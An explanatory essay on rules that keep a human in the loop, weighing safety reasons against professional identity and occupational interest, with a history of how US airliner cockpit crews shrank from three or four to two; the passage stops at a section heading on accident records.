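# Professional identity and the rules that keep a human in the loop

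## What does it mean to keep a human in the loop, and why would a profession care?

Many institutions require a trained person to operate, check or approve work that a machine could do alone. This is commonly called keeping a "human in the loop". Airlines must carry two pilots, a physician must usually sign a machine's reading of a scan, and more than forty government policies call for human involvement in algorithmic decisions, according to *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023). The stated reason is usually safety, but the people whose work these rules protect and the companies that pay them also have a stake in the rules.

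Drone landings show how these reasons get mixed up. In the late 2000s, the US Army's larger drones landed automatically, while US Air Force pilots on the ground landed Predator drones by hand. John Young, the Pentagon's departing chief weapons buyer, blamed much of the Air Force's higher loss rate on that difference, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported in 2009. The Air Force had an engineering reason for landing by hand. According to the magazine, no automatic landing system was yet available for the Predator, and the one on the Air Force's Global Hawk drone was too heavy. The Army's drone pilots were also enlisted soldiers, while the Air Force's were officers. In a paper for the Air Force's staff college, Gary Rafnson defended this arrangement by arguing that Air Force missions were riskier and more complicated.

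### In, on and out of the loop

The most widely cited definitions come from the debate over autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) sorted robotic weapons by whether they need a human command to fire, can fire by themselves under an operator who can override them, or fire with no human input. The same distinction works outside war, where a person is in the loop if they must act or approve before the system's output takes effect. A person is on the loop if the system acts by itself while they watch and can intervene. If nobody does either, humans are out of the loop.

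Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish a human in the loop from a human on the loop by their causal role. An operator is in the loop if the computer carries out its suggestion only with their approval, so nothing happens if they fall asleep. An operator is on the loop if the computer gives them a short time to veto its suggestion, so it goes ahead if they fall asleep. These arrangements are adjacent levels, 5 and 6, on an influential scale of automation, but the person's role in them is different in kind. By this test, someone whose signature is compulsory is in the loop, however routine signing has become.

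Requiring a person's approval does not make that person an effective check. Baum and Laux add that the person also needs the capacity, information and authority to be one. Human Rights Watch applied similar reasoning to operators on the loop, classing a weapon as fully autonomous if their supervision was too limited to matter.

Somebody also has to decide where the loop is. A 1965 review for NASA could divide control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, argues that this division no longer works, using adaptive cruise control as an example. The driver is in the loop for driving the car but only on the loop for keeping a set speed and distance. The Air Force's newer Reaper drone has the same ambiguity. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *MQ-9 Pilots Learn To Take Off and Land Via Satellite*, its autopilot can now take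 off and land on its own but still needs a human crew to ensure safety of flight. The crew is on the loop for the touchdown and in the loop for any decision that the aircraft cannot carry out without them. DiNapoli would drop the vocabulary altogether. That seems too strong, since being in the loop is different from being on it, but saying "there is a human in the loop" means little without specifying the decision.

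### What the required person is for

Crootof and colleagues complain that policymakers who insist on a human rarely say what they want the human to do. They count nine possible roles, which overlap. Five jobs cover most of what people say in defence of pilots and physicians:

1. Catching errors. The person compares the machine's output with other evidence and changes it where it is wrong. Michigan's unemployment agency let a program accuse claimants of fraud with no human check, and an audit later found an error rate of 93 percent. Where a person had reviewed the case, the figure was 44 percent. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a reviewer who lets through that many false accusations is not much of a safeguard.
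2. Taking over after a failure. If an autopilot sends an aircraft into a dive, the pilot is supposed to recover it. This takes practised skill and a clear view of what the automation is doing.
3. Exercising judgement. Software that estimates the risk of a treatment may assume that blood transfusions are available. A physician who knows that the patient is a Jehovah's Witness, and refuses transfusions, can set the estimate aside. The software has made no factual mistake here; its general rule does not fit the case.
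4. Bearing responsibility. Someone must answer for the result. That is fair if the person had the power and the time to change it. Otherwise the person becomes what the researcher M.C. Elish calls a "moral crumple zone", which takes the impact of blame and so protects the technology and those who built it. After the destroyer USS John McCain collided with another ship in 2017, killing ten sailors, the US Navy charged its captain with homicide, and then spent heavily on a modified version of the confusing steering system involved. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) warns that the law can make scapegoats of people for failures outside their control.
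5. Reassuring the public. Technology leaders promise that there will always be humans in the loop while leaving it unclear who they are or what they do, as Axios' *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025) observed. The promise probably has some effect. Crootof and colleagues cite a study in which people saw a legal decision as less legitimate the more AI had contributed to it.

These jobs have different requirements. A person must be able to change the result to catch errors, but Crootof and colleagues remark that a "mere powerless presence" may be enough to absorb blame. A rule can therefore be good at reassuring people and bad at correcting errors, and nobody will notice unless they measure the two separately.

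Error correction also has a well-known weakness called automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that users often favour a system's recommendation over their own judgement, especially when they are short of time or the system looks accurate. The effect of apparent accuracy is a problem for anyone designing a check, because people have good reason to relax when they are checking a machine that is usually right.

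Crootof and colleagues also list a "warm body" role, in which a person is kept in the loop to preserve their job. A rule's defenders seldom put this reason first. Crootof and colleagues say that such aims are "often cloaked in corrective arguments", since a professional who fears replacement can easily claim to be needed for catching errors. That claim may also be true, and the same rule can protect both patients and physicians' incomes. Hiding the job-protection aim does most harm when it rules out alternatives, such as requiring a more accurate machine.

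### Identity and interest

Professions want more than to protect jobs. Professional identity is the set of beliefs that members of an occupation hold about who they are and what work is properly theirs. Occupational interest is what those members gain from a rule in jobs, pay, status or control.

Identity can shape what someone sincerely believes about safety. A pilot who has spent twenty years learning to land aircraft by hand may honestly judge that a hand-flown landing is safer, and may think so partly because hand flying is what a pilot does. A union negotiator can defend a required cockpit seat out of financial interest, because it is a job, without having any opinion about accident rates. Identity and interest often coincide, but guaranteed pay might satisfy the negotiator and leave the pilot as unhappy as before.

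According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Me, My Job, and AI*, Eva Selenko and colleagues reviewed research on AI at work and concluded that technology upsets people and triggers "identity-protection responses" when it undermines the identity they draw from their jobs. They also found that workers may welcome a machine that takes over tedious tasks and brings them closer to the work they want to do.

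Ehsan and colleagues saw both reactions develop among 42 cancer-care professionals during the first year of an AI system that drafts radiation treatment plans. Planning became about 15 percent faster and the clinicians reported more confidence, but after a few months some began to worry. One said "I approve too quickly", and others feared becoming "bystanders in their own practice". These remarks are hard to classify as only about safety or only about self-image, because a specialist who approves too quickly endangers patients and is also losing the skill that made them a specialist. The evidence comes from interviews, workshops and think-aloud sessions in a single hospital system, so it is a better guide to what clinicians feared than to how much skill they had lost.

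### The navy as a society

The historian Elting Morison (1950) wrote the classic account of identity tied to a machine, a study of how the US Navy responded to a better way to aim its guns. Before 1898, a gun pointer waited for the ship's roll to bring the sights onto the target, then fired. Percy Scott, a British officer, changed the gearing so that the pointer could keep the gun on the target throughout the roll, which greatly improved accuracy. In 1899, five American ships fired for five minutes each at a hulk and made two hits. Six years later, at the same range, a single gunner made fifteen hits in one minute.

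William Sims, an American lieutenant stationed in China, documented the method in thirteen official reports. Officials in Washington ignored them at first, then the Bureau of Ordnance replied that the method was impossible because its experiments had shown that five men could not turn the gear fast enough. The bureau had run the experiments on solid ground, without the ship's motion that helped the men at sea. Sims finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, who brought him home in 1902 and made him Inspector of Target Practice.

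Some of the resistance is easy to explain. Sims was junior, abrasive and 8,000 miles away, he was criticising equipment to the people who had designed it, and the navy had just won a war with the old gunnery. Morison thought it mattered more that the navy "is not only an armed force: it is a society", with its routines, ranks and loyalties built around its weapons. He attributed the opposition to honest disbelief, attachment to devices with which the opponents identified, and defence of the society to which they belonged. Their fears for that society were well founded. A good gun pointer had been something of an artist and now became a trained technician. Careers were also at stake, because gunnery officers, whom nobody had taken very seriously, became powerful, and the promotion lists soon reflected it.

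The battleship later inspired the same loyalty. Morison recalls a 1920s joke that officers defended it against the aircraft carrier because it was "a more comfortable home", and he did not think this a foolish reason. In *Technological Identity and Autonomous Systems*, Hallgren (2019) calls the sense of self that people find in using a technology "technological identity". He quotes an ensign who wrote in 1930 that few pictures in the Louvre would surpass a battleship in a navy man's eyes. Hallgren, who was training to be a naval aviator, also found that many officers adapted. In their professional journal, they presented aircraft as a new means to sea power, the battleship's old purpose, and so kept their idea of what a navy was for.

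Neither author can prove what motivated these men. Morison infers motive from conduct, and a government bureau can make a bad argument out of hurt pride or haste as easily as out of fear for a threatened way of life. His case does establish that experts can be badly wrong about how their own equipment performs, and that some of them may be sincere about it.

### Jurisdiction and closure

Sociologists have paid more attention to professions' own interests. In *The System of Professions* (1988), Andrew Abbott argued that professions compete for jurisdiction, an occupation's recognised claim to a given kind of work. They press these claims in law, before the public and in the workplace, using abstract knowledge to redefine problems as their own. Troubles such as grief and anxiety, for example, were once largely the clergy's responsibility. Neurologists and then psychiatrists redefined many of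 them as medical conditions, and psychologists and social workers later claimed the same work.

Such contests often end in compromise. One occupation may do the work under another's supervision, as nurses have long done under physicians. New technology upsets these settlements because it can open a task to cheaper workers or remove the need for a worker altogether. A rule that a physician must approve a machine's diagnosis can be seen as a similar compromise, which lets the physician keep jurisdiction over work the machine now does.

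Occupational closure is a related idea about who may enter a trade. Max Weber observed that people competing for a living tend to pick a characteristic their rivals lack and use it to shut them out. A medieval guild that let only its own members sell cloth in a town was practising closure. Frank Parkin later distinguished two forms of closure. In exclusion, a group keeps out those below it, for example by making a licensing exam harder to pass. In usurpation, a group tries to take advantages from those above it, as nurses do when they campaign for the right to prescribe drugs.

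Eliot Freidson studied how medicine secured what he called "organized autonomy" with the support of political and economic elites. *Boundary work and social closure* recounts how control over referrals and clinical decisions then gave physicians a "market shelter". For instance, if patients can see a specialist only after a physician refers them, no other occupation can compete for that first visit.

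A rule that keeps a human in the loop reserves a task for people, and if it names a licence, it also determines which people. "A physician must check this scan" is more restrictive than "someone must check this scan", so it needs a further argument. There may well be a good one, since licences also keep out the incompetent. Closure theory explains who gains from a restriction, but not whether patients would be safer without it.

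### The other interested parties

Employers, like professions, have something to gain. The Association for Psychological Science notes that business priorities such as efficiency usually drive the adoption of AI. An employer who has to pay for a pilot or physician saves money if a regulator agrees that the person is unnecessary, so the employer has a motive to find the machine safe.

Manufacturers can sell a product more easily if it needs no operator, but an operator can give them someone to blame when something goes wrong. After two Boeing 737 Max airliners crashed, the pilots were blamed. Investigators then found a flaw in the automated flight-control system and learned that Boeing had misled the regulator about it, which left the pilots' training materials without adequate information. In such a case, a company can benefit from having a human in the loop even while it withholds information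 that person needs to do the job.

At least three sides have a stake in a dispute over a rule that keeps a human in the loop: the occupation, the employer and the manufacturer. All of them are likely to argue in terms of safety, and the passengers and patients who bear the risk depend on someone checking what each side says.

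## How can one tell a safety reason from an occupational one?

Asking the interested parties for their reasons settles little when they all cite safety. A regulator cannot easily ask anyone else, because the people who know the most about the risks tend to have a stake in the rules. Pilots know the most about how flights go wrong, followed by engineers at companies that hope to sell an aircraft needing fewer pilots. Cardiologists know the most about misread heart tracings, and many earn fees for reading them.

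A regulator who relies on such people can be misled without being bribed or threatened. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who once ran the White House office that reviews federal regulations, calls this "epistemic capture" in ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022). Regulators come to believe only part of the truth, or something false, because of whom they hear from. Sunstein thinks that people's wishes also affect what they believe. When a collaborator suggested killing off Luke Skywalker, the film-maker George Lucas answered, "I don't like that and I don't believe that", and the dislike came first. Similarly, a pilot may come to disbelieve the case for a smaller crew because he dislikes it, and an airline executive may come to disbelieve the claim that a second pilot is worth the salary for the same reason.

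### Bootleggers and Baptists

*Bootleggers and Baptists* (Yandle, 1983) is a well-known economic account of rules that serve both moral and financial interests. Yandle joined a US government council in 1976 to review proposed regulations. He found that companies did not always oppose costly rules, and that some were afraid he would get rid of them. He named his explanation after laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for these laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained because their legal competitors had to close for the day. Yandle applied the idea to workers as well as companies, since both want protection from technological change.

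The self-interested party usually cares about a rule's details. Yandle (1999) pointed out in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* that bootleggers wanted less competition, not less drinking, so they would not support a ban on Sunday drinking. His best example is a 1977 US law that made new coal-fired power plants install scrubbers, which clean the exhaust gas, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the eastern producers of dirty coal, because the law removed their western rivals' advantage.

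Yandle therefore treats it as a clue when a rule prescribes a technology instead of a result, or goes easy on those already in the business. "Two pilots in every cockpit" prescribes a means, whereas a maximum accident rate would prescribe a result. The clue is weak, because Yandle's earlier article also gives a more innocent reason for regulators to like simple, uniform rules, which is that they are easier to enforce and leave fewer decisions to get wrong. For example, an inspector can count the pilots in a cockpit but can't directly observe an accident rate of one in several million.

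The main objection, made on the economics blog Facts and Other Stubborn Things (2013), is that almost any policy worth arguing about has sincere and self-interested supporters on both sides. The blogger's example is the minimum wage, which some people oppose because they think it hurts poor workers and some employers oppose because they want cheap labour. A smaller cockpit crew can likewise appeal to engineers who sincerely believe that people cause most errors, and to airlines that would save a salary. Yandle's account helps explain why a rule lasts, but finding a bootlegger behind the rule does not show whether the Baptists are right.

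### Regulatory capture

In *The theory of economic regulation*, the economist George Stigler (1971) had argued more broadly that industries "as a rule" acquire regulation and that it works mainly for their benefit. Economists now call this regulatory capture. A favour may be worth a great deal to each member of a small group while costing each voter very little, so the group pays for lobbying and the voters never look into it. Such groups often prefer a restriction to a cash subsidy, because they would have to share the cash with newcomers. Stigler predicted that every occupation with enough political power would try to control entry.

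Stigler tested this on eleven licensed occupations, from barbers to physicians. Large occupations concentrated in cities should find it easier to organise, so he checked whether states where an occupation was larger and more urban had licensed it earlier. Every statistically significant result supported this prediction, but more than half the results were not significant, and he called the results "not robust".

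Stigler also expected a small occupation to have trouble getting a licence if it worked for a few employers in one industry, since those employers could organise against it. Airline pilots are a small occupation with a few large employers, while physicians have traditionally served a scattered public. On Stigler's reasoning, physicians should find it easier to win a rule requiring their signature than pilots would to win one requiring their presence in the cockpit. This makes it harder to explain cockpit rules by capture alone.

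Sunstein rejects Stigler's theory as a general rule. In 2014, for instance, the US government required rear-view cameras in new cars, at an expected cost of more than $600 million a year, even though car companies strenuously opposed the rule. But he accepts that Stigler's suspicion is plausible for occupational licensing. Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further, makes a similar distinction in a passage reproduced in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). He finds that capture fits trucking and licensing but does not easily explain the environmental and other social regulation that followed. Rules that keep a human in the loop belong to both categories, because they are safety rules that often work by reserving a task for licence holders.

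Even the licensing evidence has another explanation. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that states where an occupation was large and urban may have licensed it earlier because more customers there needed protection. Looking for who gained from a rule does not help much either. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, quote the economist Roger Noll's warning that because all regulation redistributes income, a search for winners "is virtually certain to succeed".

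Carpenter and Moss say that anyone who alleges capture must give an account of the public interest that evidence could refute, show that policy shifted away from that interest, and prove that the interested group meant to cause the shift and had a real part in doing so. They focus on industry but note that labour unions can capture a rule too. A critic of a two-pilot rule would therefore have to say what crew would serve passengers best and show that the union had pushed the rule away from it. Showing that the rule preserves pilots' jobs would not be enough. An airline's critics would have to meet the same test if a regulator allowed one pilot.

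### Six tests of a stated reason

Few disputes produce that much evidence, but outsiders can still ask six more modest questions. They should ask both members of the occupation and those who would profit from removing the person.

1. Does the required person have a working task? If nobody can name a decision that might turn out differently without them, the safety reason is in trouble. But someone who is idle on a normal day may be essential on a rare bad one, and a useless requirement may survive out of habit. Employers can also empty the job themselves. A hospital that allows a physician twenty seconds per scan can later report that physicians hardly ever change a result.

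2. Does the rule cover the cases that caused the harm? If most missed cancers came from scans that patients had too late, a second signature on every scan would do little for those patients. An airline that wants to remove a pilot on the strength of calm flights has a similar gap, because its evidence leaves out the storms and failures that the pilot is there for. A poor fit is not proof of bad faith, given how much regulators like simple rules.

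3. Does the position change when the evidence changes? DuPont, the largest maker of the ozone-destroying chemicals known as CFCs, publicly denied from 1975 to 1986 that the science justified cutting production, according to Smith (1998). It then lobbied for a binding treaty. Scientists had discovered the ozone hole in the meantime, but an international ban also offered DuPont new and more profitable markets, as Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's money in the air*. Its interests and the evidence had moved together, so its change of mind cannot show which of them mattered. It is better to ask both sides in advance what result would change their minds. A union that can name no trial result, or a manufacturer that can name no failure, is not really arguing from evidence.

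4. Does the position change when jobs are protected? If a union drops its warnings once the employer guarantees every member's job, danger was probably not its main concern, although it may have accepted a risk it still believed in. If the warnings continue, the reason could be safety or professional identity. For the employer, the equivalent is to take away the saving. An airline that thinks second pilots cause errors should want them gone even if it had to spend their salaries on other safety measures.

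5. Do neutral inquiries agree? Governments sometimes set one up, as the United States did in 1981 over the size of airline crews. An inquiry without a stake may still depend on people who have one for its information, and if two panels use the same manufacturer's data, their agreement counts only once. Permanent regulators raise a further worry. In 1892 the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the new railroad commission, because it would come round to the railroads' view as it aged. Carpenter and Moss caution that this famous letter is only a prediction by an interested man.

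6. Do experts without a stake hold the same view? These might be accident investigators, academics, or practitioners in a country with a different rule. Retired pilots have no job to lose but may have kept the identity, and an academic may depend on a manufacturer's grant. The people with the least at stake may also have the least experience of the work, so practitioners are not necessarily wrong when they disagree with them.

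One bad answer proves little, but if one side gives several that all favour its own income, outsiders have good reason to stop taking its expertise on trust. They can look at the data themselves, though in aviation there will often not be enough.

### What a record without accidents can prove

Fatal airline accidents are so rare that a record without one is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Surgeons have the same problem when they report operations without complications. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, remind them of a formula that statisticians call the rule of three. If something has not happened in n cases, and n is greater than 30, the upper limit of the 95 percent confidence interval for its rate is about 3/n.

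If each flight has a probability p of an accident, the probability that n flights all end safely is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the value of p at which a clean record would occur 5 percent of the time, so (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For a very small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p is about 3/n.

*Estimating risk when zero events have been observed* gives the example of a hospital with too few heart-monitored beds, which puts low-risk patients with a suspected heart attack in ordinary beds. After 100 patients, none has had a cardiac arrest. By the rule of three, the true risk could still be as high as 3 percent, which few people would accept to free up a monitored bed.

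Showing that airliners have fewer than one fatal accident per 10 million flights takes about 30 million flights without one. Airlines made 38.7 million flights in 2025 and had eight fatal accidents, according to IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association. That is one accident for every 4.8 million flights. The table shows how long a trial would take at 1,000 flights a day.

| Flights with no fatal accident | 95% upper limit on the rate | Length of trial |
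|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1 in 3,300 | 10 days |
| 1 million | 1 in 333,000 | 2.7 years |
| 14.5 million | 1 in 4.8 million (the 2025 rate) | 40 years |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 82 years |

Today's airlines would almost certainly fail the 30-million-flight trial, since at the 2025 rate they would have about six fatal accidents during it. Even an arrangement with a true rate of one fatal accident per 10 million flights would have only a 5 percent chance of completing the trial without one. An arrangement ten times safer than that would have a 74 percent chance.

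One can hardly tell a safe change from a dangerous one with a shorter trial. Suppose an airline removes a pilot and then completes a million flights without a fatal accident. The chance of such a record would be 81 percent if the change left the 2025 rate as it was, and still 66 percent if it doubled the rate.

The calculation assumes that every flight carries the same risk and that somebody would notice the event. When a record shows no events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly people looked, how many cases they studied and for how long. Nobody overlooks an airliner crash, but a missed tumour may come to light years later or never. However, medicine needs fewer cases to show that a risk is acceptably low. If patients could accept a miss rate of one in 100, about 300 cases without a miss would be enough to show that the rate was no higher.

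### Who has to prove it

When neither side can collect the data, the outcome often depends on which side has the burden of proof. Aviation regulators may require people who propose a new arrangement to show that it provides an "equivalent level of safety" to the old one. Direct proof that a smaller crew is as safe would take millions of flights that the existing rule forbids, so the second pilot stays. If pilots instead had to show that the smaller crew was more dangerous, direct proof would take crashes, and without it the second pilot would be removed.

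There is a good argument for putting the burden of proof on those who want change, because the existing arrangement has a track record and nobody can undo a crash. But this also protects whoever is already in place. Yandle observes that consumer groups who support cautious drug approval help the companies whose drugs are already approved. The existing arrangement may also never have met the same burden. If the rule requiring a person dates from a time when no machine could do the work, nobody had to prove that the person made the machine safer.

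Regulators and researchers therefore turn to near-misses and simulators. Near-misses are far more common than crashes. If a dangerous loss of speed happens once in 10,000 flights, a trial of 100,000 flights should produce about ten, and researchers would notice if the number tripled. But they can draw conclusions about crashes only by assuming that the same share of near-misses would turn into crashes under the new arrangement. That is doubtful when the change removes a pilot, who may have kept many of these events from becoming crashes. A pilot flying alone also has no colleague to report what went wrong.

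Researchers can stage the same engine fire a hundred times in a simulator and compare how one pilot and two pilots handle it. But the pilots expect an emergency, and the trial's designers choose which ones they face. A European study of single-pilot flying had to rely on indirect evidence because large airliners do not fly with one pilot.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends putting all such evidence into a starting estimate of the risk, then updating it with the record of zero events. The paper holds that it is "better to be candid than conservative". This approach makes the assumptions explicit, but it does not end the dispute, because a union and a manufacturer will choose different starting estimates, and a few thousand safe flights will barely change either one.

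### An interested party can be right

An argument's source does not settle whether it is sound. DuPont had a financial reason to want a treaty on CFCs, yet *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol* (DeSombre, 2000) notes that the resulting effort to protect the ozone layer is by most accounts a complete success. Sunstein makes the general point that a rule may benefit the public even if a company sought it to hurt competitors. Finding out whether it does takes an estimate of the rule's costs and benefits.

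Motive matters most when people ask to be believed on their own authority. If a pilot argues that a cockpit fire needs one person to fly and another to fight it, researchers can test the claim in a simulator, and the pilot's salary is irrelevant. If the pilot says that thirty years of experience have shown two pilots to be safer, listeners have to rely on a judgement that self-interest or professional identity may have biased. An airline's confidential risk assessment deserves the same caution until the airline publishes the data. People with a stake in the outcome also choose which facts to mention, so it helps to ask their opponents what is missing.

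Even when an occupation has provably bent a rule in its own favor, the right response depends on how much the rule still benefits the public. Carpenter and Moss distinguish strong capture, which leaves the public worse off than it would be with no rule or an entirely new one, from weak capture, which reduces a rule's benefits without eliminating them. For example, physicians might have secured a signature requirement that covers too many scans, while their review still catches dangerous errors on some of them. It would make sense to limit the requirement to those scans, since repealing it would let the errors through.

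## Why did airliners go from three or four crew members to two?

Airlines have already removed people from the cockpit, after more than thirty years of dispute over crew complement, the number and kind of crew members required there. Both sides based their arguments on safety. In the United States, the dispute largely ended in 1981, when a presidential task force compared the accident records of two-person and three-person crews.

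The first argument over crew size was about whether airliners needed a second pilot. In 1930 many American airliners flew with only one, and the Department of Commerce, which then regulated aviation, proposed requiring a copilot on every three-engined aircraft. An executive at Colonial Airways, which averaged about seven passengers a trip, called the cost of a larger crew "an economic absurdity", and the department backed down. A year later it required a copilot on airliners that weighed at least 15,000 pounds or could carry at least 15 passengers, and on some smaller ones if the pilot flew five or more hours a day. Few aircraft were that large in 1931, but the next generation was, so two pilots soon became normal. Nick Komons, the historian of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), recounts this in FAA World (1981), the agency's staff magazine.

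The third crew member started out as a mechanic. Pan American put one on its Latin American flights in 1933 because the airfields there had few people who could repair an aircraft. On some of its later flying boats, the mechanic, by then called a flight engineer, could reach the engines in flight. By 1940, when TWA added a flight engineer to its Boeing Stratoliner, the job was mainly to take over manual tasks from the pilots, which a machine might one day do instead.

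### The 80,000-pound rule

Four-engined airliners became common after the Second World War, and pilots complained that two people could not manage them. By their count, the pre-war DC-3 had 188 cockpit items that needed attention, the DC-4 had 343 and the DC-6 had 445. Lockheed's Constellation had 629, but Lockheed had assigned 395 of them to a flight engineer with his own panel, which left the pilots with 234. The Air Line Pilots Association, the main pilots' union, wanted other manufacturers to do the same.

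Most manufacturers and airlines told the government that domestic flights did not need a flight engineer. The exceptions were Lockheed and two airlines committed to the Constellation, as McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) noted in *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*. Lockheed had a commercial motive. Hopkins (2000) points out in *Flying the Line Volume II*, a history commissioned by the pilots' union, that Lockheed's rival Douglas would have gained a decisive advantage by selling an equally large aircraft that needed one fewer crew member. Lockheed was in much the same position as the eastern coal producers in Yandle's account of scrubbers, since requiring a flight engineer would cost it nothing and handicap a competitor.

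After a series of fatal crashes in early 1947, President Truman appointed a board of inquiry. On its recommendation, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which made the safety rules at the time, held hearings. In April 1948 it required a flight engineer on every four-engined airliner with a maximum take-off weight above 80,000 pounds.

The rule had little to do with the crashes. According to FAA World, the lack of a flight engineer had not caused any of them, even indirectly. Most had involved the DC-4, which weighed 73,000 pounds and so was exempt from the general requirement. Komons suspects that the board left the DC-4 out to limit the cost to airlines. Weight was also a poor measure of the pilots' workload, which depended on the design of the cockpit.

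The DC-6 was the only aircraft already flying with two people that the rule affected. American Airlines asked for an exemption, saying there was "nothing whatever for a flight engineer to do" on it. The cockpit had no engineer's station, so he would have to sit in the jump seat, a spare seat where he could not reach any of the controls. The board replied that he would still add to safety as an extra pair of eyes. It had introduced the rule to relieve pilots of mechanical work, but this new justification let Douglas and the airlines avoid the expense of rebuilding the cockpit. Komons may have judged the rule harshly because he worked for the agency that later abolished it, but it is still hard to justify requiring an engineer who could not reach the controls.

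The pilots may still have been right that hundreds of dials and levers were too much for two people. Nobody settled the question by measuring the workload, and US regulators did not base the required crew size on workload until 1965.

### Who would get the third seat?

The board did not specify the flight engineer's duties or whether he should be a mechanic or a pilot. Eight airlines followed Pan American in using mechanics, four used pilots, and United used both. Delta chose pilots because its executives expected trouble from a mechanic who could never become a captain.

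Pilots and flight engineers then fought over jurisdiction in the way Abbott described. The pilots' union refused to admit flight engineers as direct members, and in December 1948 the American Federation of Labor chartered a separate union, the Flight Engineers' International Association. When the engineers struck at United in 1955, the airline broke the strike by putting members of the pilots' union in their seats. One pilot remembered an airline where chalk marks on the cockpit floor showed who was responsible for what, which probably did not help safety. Also in 1955, the Teamsters union asked the federation to expel the pilots' union for raiding other workers' jobs, and Hopkins thinks it came very close to succeeding.

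In 1956 the pilots' union opened its membership to anyone who worked on the flight deck. It also resolved that a qualified pilot must fill every crew position on jets and turboprops, including the engineer's. Airlines were about to introduce the Boeing 707 and the Douglas DC-8, each of which could do the work of five DC-6s without needing more pilots than a single DC-6. Pilots could not know whether air traffic would grow fast enough to keep them all employed.

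In negotiations, the union argued on safety grounds that jets flew higher and faster, so the crew had to coordinate more closely, and that a third pilot could replace one of the others in an emergency. The second point is good, since a mechanic could not land the aircraft. But the timing suggests that jobs mattered too. A former president of the union described the whole history of air transport as the crew's fear that the machine would "displace the people".

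American Airlines gave the third seat to its mechanics. When a pilots' strike then threatened to idle its expensive new jets, it agreed to carry another pilot as well, and other airlines did the same. The fourth man sat in the observer's seat on full pay with no meaningful duties. People called him the "featherbird", after featherbedding, the practice of paying for unnecessary workers. Railways alleged that employing firemen on diesel locomotives was also featherbedding.

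Airlines took nearly six years to get rid of the fourth crew member. In 1961 the National Mediation Board, a federal labour agency, sided with the pilots in a dispute over the third seat at one airline. This set off labour action at others, and President Kennedy appointed a commission under Nathan Feinsinger to determine the rights of the pilots' and engineers' unions. Meanwhile pilots, who had originally asked for an engineer to help them, crossed the engineers' picket lines and took their jobs. By the end, crews were back to three and the pilots' union controlled the third seat at all but four US airlines.

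### Three people in a cockpit built for two

In 1965 the FAA replaced the weight limit with a workload test. A manufacturer now had to show that its proposed crew was large enough, given each person's workload, the controls within reach and the kind of flying involved. By then, designers had automated much of the engineer's job or moved it to the pilots, and the FAA approved the Douglas DC-9 for two people that year. Hopkins suspects that Douglas had designed the first version to weigh 78,500 pounds so that it would stay under the old limit, a precaution that proved unnecessary.

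Pilots disagreed about how many crew members the new jets needed. Delta's pilots evaluated the DC-9 and agreed in 1964 to fly it with a crew of two. After its first year in service, the pilot who had led the evaluation polled everyone flying it, and only two out of 75 wanted a third person. The national union nevertheless decided in 1966 that every new type of jet must have three pilots. The decision was aimed first at the Boeing 737, which the FAA approved for two pilots in 1967.

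The union won a third pilot on the 737 at several airlines, mostly through arbitration. He sat in the jump seat, which an FAA inspector could claim without notice, so the airline could not give him any essential duties. Still, the arbitrators at United concluded after a long evaluation that a third pilot would contribute to safety while the aircraft was new, though two should eventually be enough. In 1971 another arbitrator allowed Aloha Airlines to fly with two pilots because it operated in light traffic and fair weather, but endorsed three for other American operators.

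Pilots at Piedmont accepted two-person crews in return for higher pay and shorter hours, and those at Frontier made a similar deal. These deals weaken the safety argument but don't refute it, because the union's position was that three pilots were safer, not that two were unsafe. Pilots at Wien Air Alaska held out much longer. They went on strike in 1977, partly over the third crew member, and stayed out for almost two years before accepting a crew of two.

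Jobs were plainly part of the dispute at United. Hopkins reports that the leader of United's pilots knew in 1968 that the airline would lay off many junior pilots once the 737 replaced the three-person Boeing 727 on many routes. The union had little to gain from publishing this, so it is more credible than the same claim from an airline.

### A task force to avert a walkout

The final dispute over crew size concerned the DC-9-80, a longer version of the DC-9 that the FAA approved for two pilots in August 1980. A third pilot in each crew could cost an airline $200,000 a year per aircraft, according to an estimate in the second part of Komons's history in FAA World (1981), because an airline needed four crews to keep one aircraft busy.

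The union's president, J. J. O'Donnell, answered that manufacturers install backup systems in case the main ones fail, so a cockpit should have a backup pilot too. Pilots now make the same argument for keeping two. He also accused the FAA of making "back room deals" with manufacturers. According to *Tensions, Trials, and Tribulations* (Kraus, 2023), an FAA history of the period, the union launched a publicity campaign in December 1980 and then threatened a one-day national stoppage on 2 March 1981 unless the president appointed independent experts. Ronald Reagan's new administration agreed to appoint a task force, the union called off the walkout, and O'Donnell promised to abide by the result.

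The task force had three members. John McLucas had led the FAA until 1977 and was a former Secretary of the Air Force, Fred Drinkwater ran aircraft operations at a NASA research centre, and Lieutenant General Howard Leaf was the Air Force's inspector general. None of them worked for an airline, an aircraft manufacturer or a pilots' union, though McLucas was judging a decision by his former agency. They had 120 days. They borrowed most of their experts from NASA and the Air Force, held ten days of public hearings, visited manufacturers in America and Europe, and rode in the cockpit on dozens of flights.

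### Which crew had fewer accidents?

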